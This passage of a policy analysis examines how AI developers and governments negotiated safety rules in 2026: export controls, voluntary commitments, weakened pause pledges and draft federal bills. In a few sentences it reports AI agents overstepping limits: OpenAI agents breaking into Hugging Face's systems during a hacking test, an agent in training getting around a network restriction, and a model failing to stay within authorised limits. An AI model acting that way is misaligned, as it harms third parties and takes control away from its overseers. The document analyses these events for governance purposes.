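Commerce first eased the controls on 26 June, allowing listed American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

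By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised designated government partners earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power, and prompt warnings about serious misuse. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

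Other factors may have contributed. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked for the restrictions to end, and in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress had questioned the new use of export law. An official had told Axios at the outset that the models needed to stay locked down only until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor mattered.

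If the official's account of a refused pause is right, the government asked for a pause without success, then got one within hours by ordering it. Even on Anthropic's account, the order stopped a product that the company wanted to keep selling. This is strong evidence against premise 3, though the speed depended on Congress having passed the statute eight years earlier. A legislature can avoid Donelan's timing problem by granting a power in advance and letting officials use it when a model arrives. Anthropic could not have avoided the order by relocating, because the letter also restricted sending the models abroad.

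The order also counts against premise 2, because Anthropic offered the government more access afterwards, while it still faced the threat of new controls. OpenAI made concessions without an order, saying on 26 June that it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to vetted partners. It had just seen a competitor lose its newest products overnight. A credible threat of that kind should make a company concede more voluntarily, as it does in Segerson and Miceli's model of polluting firms.

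An order works better for stopping something than for getting good information. Officials can easily see whether a model is on sale, but not whether a company has tested it properly or told them everything it found. Haste also makes mistakes more likely. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that it didn't need such a review. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If that is correct, the government forced a widely used product offline with very little gain in safety.

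### Approval before release in China

Under interim measures that took effect in China on 15 August 2023, developers of publicly available generative AI services that can influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, regulators treat this filing as a condition of launch. Under a technical standard issued in February 2024, developers were to assemble at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and check that it refused at least 95% of a sample.

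Developers complied with the requirement to get approval before release, which shows that AI companies can accept such a term. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, after receiving approval, and by the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 services that had completed the national filing.

But the number of AI services approved in China is weaker evidence for other governments than it appears. Chinese developers depend on their home market and on a state that can close their services and punish them in many other ways. They also have little room to campaign publicly against a rule or challenge it in court. And the count leaves out developers that stayed away, whatever their reasons, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which never applied for approval and don't offer their models in mainland China.

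The assessments also deal largely with illegal and politically sensitive content, so a developer can pass without showing that its model is safe from catastrophic misuse. The measures exempt research and development that doesn't serve the Chinese public. In the United States, a requirement that officials approve a chatbot's answers would probably face a First Amendment challenge. The EU has more legal freedom to require approval, but its AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models without it.

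### What obedience can hide

A company can comply with a rule and still defeat its purpose, particularly when it writes the standard itself. The NYU center quotes one developer's framework as saying that "we may also solicit external expert input", a statement no auditor could find the company had violated. The dispute over whether OpenAI followed its own framework under SB 53 centered on similar ambiguity. Once a company can be fined for breaking a promise, its safest legal response is to promise less. Illinois provides some protection by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, but this doesn't help when a framework was vague from the start.

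Binding rules may also make companies more careful about what they put in writing. The engrossed Illinois bill allows redactions for trade secrets and security, and exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law. There are good reasons for both, but outsiders would have to rely on officials to notice when a company's reports become less detailed. The EU's AI Office has only begun to ask for such information, so it is too early to tell whether companies disclose more under compulsion than they did voluntarily.

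Obeying one government can lead a developer to cooperate less with another. In September, the White House wanted new models kept from the UK's AI Security Institute. It issued no public order, but after June neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could assume that its requests were optional. The US government's power over developers had made Anthropic more open with American testers, and it may also have caused British testers to lose access.

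Companies that obey a rule can keep trying to change it. The Illinois bill lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard, but only if that standard requires audits and incident reports at least as demanding as the state's. A weaker federal law wouldn't qualify, but Congress could use it to override the state law. Opponents of the audit have until January 2028, when the first one is due, to persuade Congress to do that.

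## Commitments kept and weakened under voluntary terms

Premise 4 is that what mild terms preserve is worth more than what stricter terms would add. This assumes that developers keep their promises over time. The commitments of 2023 and 2024 test that assumption under favourable conditions, because the companies had agreed to the wording or written it themselves.

### Scores for the White House commitments

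Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed in about 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if its own documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed it had done what it promised.

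"Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" scored 16 companies on whether their publicly disclosed behavior met the commitments they made in 2023. The average score was 53%. The frontier developers did much better than most of the others, with OpenAI at 83%, Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Meta at 67%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. xAI never signed the commitments.

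Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta, scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements. But all 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically.

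These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company might guard its weights well but not say so, to avoid helping thieves, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents abuse material from being detected.

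A bigger problem for premise 4 is that the study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the promises better. If OpenAI would have tested its models anyway, those tests aren't a benefit of the mild terms. M, the value of those terms, should include only what companies did because they had promised.

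### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check. The number of signatories grew from 16 to 20. An early 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 that had published a framework and seven that had published nothing. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents with a narrower purpose. Little had changed by November 2025, when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the 20 without a framework, including all three Chinese signatories. All five frontier developers had published frameworks by then, though xAI finished its framework late.

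Publishing something was the easiest part of the promise. The Midas Project, the watchdog that later accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, judged in February 2025 that most of the original 16 companies had not met every part of it, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment of the frameworks. It compared twelve of them using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers scored what each framework promised, and the wording was often too vague to tell whether a company had kept its word. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for serious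 steps such as pausing development. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't surprising that a young industry falls short of nuclear standards. Their comparison of the companies with one another is more useful for premise 2. A company that adopted the best practice from any competitor's framework on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. At least one developer had accepted each of these practices voluntarily, so a drafter could ask for much more than the typical framework contains before reaching terms that every developer has avoided. However, no company has accepted all of these practices together.

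The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has newer grades, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Developer | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | B− | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | C− | D+ | D |
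| xAI | Not a signatory | D | F | D |

Some frameworks had improved. Meta had added provisions on loss of control, which its 2025 framework lacked, and Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation and the use of models inside the company. The Future of Life Institute noted that five developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, which suggests that legal requirements contributed to the improvements.

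But its reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers' grades depend on judgment, but anyone can check the finding about Anthropic and OpenAI by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

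### What Anthropic's pledge required

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment covered deployment as well as development.

Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to develop better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic activated the tier of safeguards that includes these filters in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy.

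Anthropic also loosened the policy several times before 2026. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated the stricter safeguards, it narrowed their security standard to no longer require protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. It gave a reason for each change, for instance that rushed assessments left less time for thorough ones.

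Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, went much further. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its promises to delay a model now depend on where its competitors stand.

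| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
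| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close and at least one can't make a strong safety argument | No promise to delay |

The policy's three promises do not cover the case in the last row. That case may be the most likely, because several developers are close together and one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. Under the July 2026 version, a model meets it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI research by machines has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

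In exchange, outsiders get more information. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and has to give outside reviewers a nearly complete copy in certain circumstances. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress toward them, but describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments.

Later revisions restored a little of what version 3.0 removed. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases outside the three promises. Anthropic had added the first wording of this kind in April and described it as mostly a clarification. This wording is much weaker than a promise to pause, since the company could consider pausing and then decide against it.

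### The case for and against dropping it

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, models passed the quick tests, so Anthropic couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies finished after more powerful models were available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, since the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

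These reasons rested on the argument that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and Semafor reported that a board member defended more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

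One of the index's reviewers replied that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Others described a race to the bottom, in which each developer excuses itself by pointing to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable as a prediction, but the company acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and it gave up the pledge before it had lost anything by pausing. It had also originally planned to use dangerous thresholds to persuade governments to act, and a leading company would probably have persuaded them better by stopping training than by publishing a report. Anthropic would lose money by pausing, so it is not an impartial judge of whether its pause would make the world less safe.

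Anthropic considered defining the higher safeguards so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose. It rewrote the policy openly instead, so critics could see what it had dropped. If it had diluted the definitions, the pledge might have looked intact.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dated 15 April 2025 made the company's safeguards partly dependent on competitors. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions are that OpenAI first confirms that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

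The clause's rationale is sensible, because OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding a model that helps with cyberattacks if a competitor already offers the public a similar one. The public acknowledgment should also make it hard for OpenAI to use the clause quietly, and it doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment so far.

But the last two conditions are weaker than they look. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor releases a similar model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 55% and still be more protective than the competitor. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely risen, because attackers would use the competitor's model anyway. If a third company then applied the same reasoning to OpenAI's model, each step might look harmless while safeguards across the industry weakened.

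Fortune (2025) reported that critics of OpenAI's new framework singled out this clause. The Decoder noted that the framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. Those reports gave readers a reason to doubt that OpenAI would apply the conditions strictly, though they don't show that it meant to use the clause.

Both companies' changes are also in tension with their Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds. The passage of the promise quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* makes no exception for when a competitor is careless. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, so they can relax them without formally breaking the promise.

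### Competition, strictness or a weaker threat of law

Neither company was reacting to a stricter demand from outside. OpenAI's clause refers to a competitor's release, and Anthropic complained that governments had done too little. This is a problem for the argument for mild demands, which depends on a drafter being able to secure M by not asking for too much. If companies later drop half of what the mild terms delivered, M in the earlier arithmetic falls from 40 to 20, and strict terms become worth asking for at a 20% chance of acceptance instead of 40%.

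A defender of premise 2 could answer that a promise to stop training is about as strict as a promise can be, and that Anthropic found it too strict to keep even though it had written the promise itself. An outsider who asked one company for the same promise would presumably have no more success. This is a fair reading, and it supports premise 2 for demands made of a single company.

Anthropic's weakening of its pledge doesn't show that it would reject a strict rule binding every developer, because competition made the pledge so hard to keep. Anthropic kept its stricter standards as recommendations for the whole industry and promised to match its competitors if all of them could show that their models were safe. That promise demands little of Anthropic while nobody expects the condition to be met, so it is only modest evidence that Anthropic would accept a strict rule for everyone.

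A weaker threat of legislation could also explain the timing, as Segerson and Miceli's model would predict. Both changes came after the Trump administration took office and a federal safety law had become less likely, and Anthropic cited the political climate. If the weaker threat was the main cause, a credible bill might have preserved the pledge better than a milder request.

Fear of fines under California law is unlikely to be the main explanation for these changes. California began enforcing developers' published frameworks eight weeks before Anthropic's rewrite, which could have encouraged Anthropic to promise less, but Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with that law. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements, and it added its clause before California passed the law.

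### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused more than once in 2026, which suggests that competition does not make it impossible for one developer to slow down alone. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August.

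On 20 September, an agent in training got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

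OpenAI's competitors carried on, with Anthropic releasing Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. OpenAI's pauses are therefore evidence against the idea that competition always prevents a developer from stopping alone, as is Anthropic's six-week training delay. OpenAI's pauses also count against a simple version of premise 2, because delay is one of the heaviest burdens a safety rule can impose and OpenAI accepted it without a public order.

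But OpenAI had stronger private reasons to stop than Anthropic would have had under its old pledge. OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, so continuing risked lawsuits and further damage to its reputation. It had also seen the government force a competitor's newest models offline in June. Anthropic's pledge concerned harms that would fall mostly on other people, and it could have required a pause of unknown length while the company waited for safeguards that might not yet be possible. A developer that can withstand a few weeks' delay may not be able to withstand a year's.

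OpenAI's voluntary framework may also have contributed. Reuters reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "critical", the framework's highest risk level, and that it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet tighter controls. That is how a framework should work, and it suggests M was above zero even after the adjustment clause.

OpenAI also kept control over when each pause ended. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, at most about six weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra could have come out, and no outside tester is known to have had the power to delay it.

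## Developers' requests for stricter rules in 2026

Until 2025, governments and advocates mostly made the safety demands, and developers decided how much to accept. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI asked for binding rules that the White House did not want. President Trump dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law. The argument for mild demands assumes that governments fail to get strict terms because developers refuse them. If a developer asks for a strict law and the government declines to write one, softening the law gains no further cooperation from that developer.

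The reversal was only partial. The administration had already forced two Anthropic models offline in June, so it was willing to control developers case by case and objected mainly to standing rules. The bill Anthropic drafted to make its request was also weaker in important ways than one already before Congress.

### The requests from June to November

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compared frontier models to airplanes, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. It proposed that a government agency or approved private organisations test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only over these four dangers. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism.

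He also explained why Anthropic had asked for less before. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so he thought detailed rules would probably miss them, and the company backed transparency laws instead. He agreed with the observation behind premise 3, that AI can change enormously in the years Congress takes to act, but concluded that Congress should start at once. Donelan had used the same observation to justify waiting.

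On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. In May 2023 its *Governance of superintelligence* had proposed an international authority modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, but by 2025 Altman was arguing against requiring approval before release. OpenAI has changed its position twice in three years and could change it again.

Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. The title echoed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter by AI employees that he linked to. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He wrote that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak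 to teach researchers much about the dangers.

His plan had three steps. First, developers would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do alone. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help because some agreements between competitors might be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

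Seventeen days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the government can't enforce it. The companies that had asked for rules got another voluntary commitment, as they had in 2023, although that time it was the White House that wanted more. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *AI leaders beg* that there were "no new laws, no real enforcement" by 2 December.

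On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law. Common Dreams (2026) and WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* give the details:

- Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
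- Every frontier developer would have to host embedded evaluators.
- Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build more capable ones.
- The government could stop the training or release of a model that reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's, with limits that could rise as safety techniques improve. They also wanted developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This second principle is close to the prior approval Altman had opposed in 2025.

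Altman and Brockman suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Companies could compare their figures only if they used the same test text and divided it into words the same way. Perplexity also doesn't reflect much of what a model gains from tools, which may be why they wanted to use it alongside other evaluations. At the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. The statement didn't specify who would set the thresholds or penalise a company that ignored them.

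### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act

Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies blocking a model | Foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1bn in damage | Imminent risk of harm on the same scale |
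| Causes covered | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control | Depends on the Act's definition of catastrophic risk |
| Who may block it | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| Evaluators | Register with the department | Need a license, which the government can revoke |
| State laws | Overrides some laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Also overrides some state laws on frontier safety |

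Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act have nearly the same thresholds, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, so criticism aimed only at the high number of deaths in Anthropic's draft also applies to the FRONTIER Act. The bills differ mainly in who decides whether to suspend a model. Under both, an evaluator who finds an imminent danger has 72 hours to alert the department. The FRONTIER Act would then let the secretary suspend the model, whereas Anthropic's draft would make the department persuade a judge first. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

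A judge can act within a day in an emergency, so going to court need not cause much delay. But the department would have to prove its case with whatever evidence it had at the time. It would also have to show that the danger came from one of three causes, which might not cover a model likely to cause $2bn of losses through ordinary fraud.

Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a judge involved, since no court had reviewed the Commerce Department's June order before it took effect. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act but accepted that someone who cared about safety might still limit an emergency power that a hostile president could abuse. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quoted Bullock's comments but was harsher, writing that Anthropic seemed to fear enforcement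 against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against anyone.

The draft let evaluators register without meeting any standard, and distrust of the president doesn't explain this leniency. Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer developers the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had asked in his June essay for the government to authorise and inspect evaluators, and in his November essay he wrote about licensing them, so the draft was weaker on this point than what he requested before and after it.

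The FRONTIER Act would also have evaluators do more than the Illinois audit, which checks only whether a developer followed its own safety plan. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, licensed evaluators would continually assess whether the very largest developers' plans and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A plan might fail this assessment even if it was too vague for an auditor to find that the company had broken it.

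Bullock preferred two parts of Anthropic's text, the continuing role for evaluators and the rules on what they could see. Both bills are also weak on early intervention. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wanted the government to have tools for making companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override state laws, but to different degrees. BillTrack50 lists preemption among the FRONTIER Act's provisions, and Trahan's office said the federal legislation would take over the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Anthropic's draft left child-safety and civil-rights laws alone, but the critics thought it overrode more of the rules on frontier safety and offered a weaker federal law in return.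 In June Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate".

### The backlash and the promised rewrite

Some of the draft's harshest critics usually want what Anthropic asks for in public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry", and Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad". Bullock was milder, crediting Anthropic with proposing a "pretty reasonable" bill when other developers had proposed none. But he thought a bill written in October should have gone further than one introduced in July, because the political mood had shifted toward safety.

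Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that congressional offices had asked what the June proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted because its newest ideas were not ready for legal language. He defended the role of the court but promised to rewrite the section on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down.

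Cimino's explanation accounts for the missing waiting period, which Anthropic was still working out. It explains the draft's treatment of evaluators less well, because Anthropic had asked in June for the government to authorise them. thezvi added that a bill circulated in Congress is an opening request, and that a company rarely gets more than it first asks for. That reading may be too strict, since this was an early draft shown to a few offices, but those offices did learn what Anthropic would settle for.

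### Different answers to California

On 15 October, the day before the leak, Anthropic recommended stronger rules to California. Governor Newsom had set up a working group to propose improvements to the state's AI laws and consider whether to require that developers be able to switch off their models. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators work inside leading developers and report dangers to the attorney general, who could ask a court to stop a model's release, internal use or further development. Developers would pay for the evaluators through a state fund, whereas the federal draft would let them pay evaluators directly if the fee didn't depend on the result.

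Anthropic was advising California to require outside evaluation while circulating a federal bill that would have overridden state laws on outside evaluation. The promised rewrite would remove at least part of this conflict.

The company agreed that every leading developer should have a "kill switch" to shut its models down quickly, but warned that a law concerned only with shutdowns could give false comfort. It backed more limited steps, such as stopping one AI agent or cutting off one customer. This is a sensible engineering point, because a company will hesitate to switch off a product that millions of people are using. But it would be a poor reason to leave a full shutdown requirement out of a law that also contained the limited steps.

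OpenAI's recommendations of 20 October supported evaluators inside companies and shutdown controls that the companies would operate themselves, but not court orders to block a model. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which required a shutdown capability. Anthropic had asked for courts to have the power to block a model, but doubted the value of a law on shutdown controls. A law containing only the terms both companies supported would therefore not let courts block a model.

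### Fourteen days alone, 60 to 90 by law

Amodei's proposed waiting period comes close to a test of whether a developer will accept a longer delay if its competitors must accept it too. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days on its own but asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a more capable successor.

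A waiting period matters more as AI does more of the work. Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build each model once it can use the previous one. Anthropic's own rule, a 14-day wait, would lengthen that cycle by about 12%, while the proposed law's wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50 to 75%. If AI cut the work to 30 days, the longer wait would triple or quadruple the cycle. If the work took no time, a developer could complete only four to six cycles a year under the proposed law, compared with 26 under Anthropic's rule.

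The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Anthropic's rule also exempts research on safety, alignment and security, and the company decides which research qualifies. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thought that even the proposed legal waits were too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

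The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days fits the idea that competition determines how much a developer can accept. Amodei said American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that was alone in waiting 90 days after each model could lose its whole lead. Altman and Brockman similarly complained that OpenAI had paused work in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards.

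But the 14-day wait is the only one a developer has accepted. The longer one is a request, and Anthropic risks little by making it until Congress acts. The company also described its own rule as an experiment that it might lengthen, so caution about an untested idea could explain part of the difference. The two figures show that Anthropic says competition limits what it can do alone, but it had already said so when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. If Congress wrote the 90-day version into a bill and Anthropic lobbied for it, that would be much better evidence that the company would accept stricter rules.

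### A six-week delay

Amodei also announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. He said the delay of at least six weeks was not a response to any incident, and that the company would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. The delay had let Anthropic move staff to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

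Six weeks is three times the wait Anthropic imposed on itself and more than half the shortest wait it wants the law to require. So the company could bear a fairly long delay alone, at least once. Delaying every model would hurt it more, because competitors would gain an advantage each time.

Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could cost the company revenue. Outsiders can't check the delay directly. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or would see the new one. The blogger still believed there had been some delay, because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk.

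The cost of the delay so far is hard to see. Anthropic held back general release of some newer models, but customers still got new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Its shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement, though this doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because they had known about it for a month and index funds had to buy the shares that day.

Anthropic faced pressure from its employees as well as its competitors. VandeHei and Allen noted an earlier Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. A developer that depends on a few thousand sought-after researchers may prefer delaying a model to losing them. That pressure could make a company accept a delay whatever its competitors did.

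### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but that these costs would crush the many firms that adapt small models for business customers.

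Anthropic's published proposals mostly avoid the risk Sacks described. The June framework would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A startup that customises a small model would have no duties under it. A later law could set lower thresholds, and some safety advocates would like it to cover smaller models that anyone can download and alter. The risk would then become real.

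Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, because they would make competitors adopt tests and audits that it already carries out. That benefit makes the company's support weak evidence of what it would accept if a rule worked against its interests, though a rule can help one company and still make everyone safer. The proposed 60-day waiting period is a better test, because Anthropic doesn't already wait that long.

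Karpf also argued that evaluators inside a company are useless unless the government backs them. Amodei largely agrees, and had asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. Karpf nevertheless thought that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. They disagree over whether a company that will have to follow the rules should draft them.

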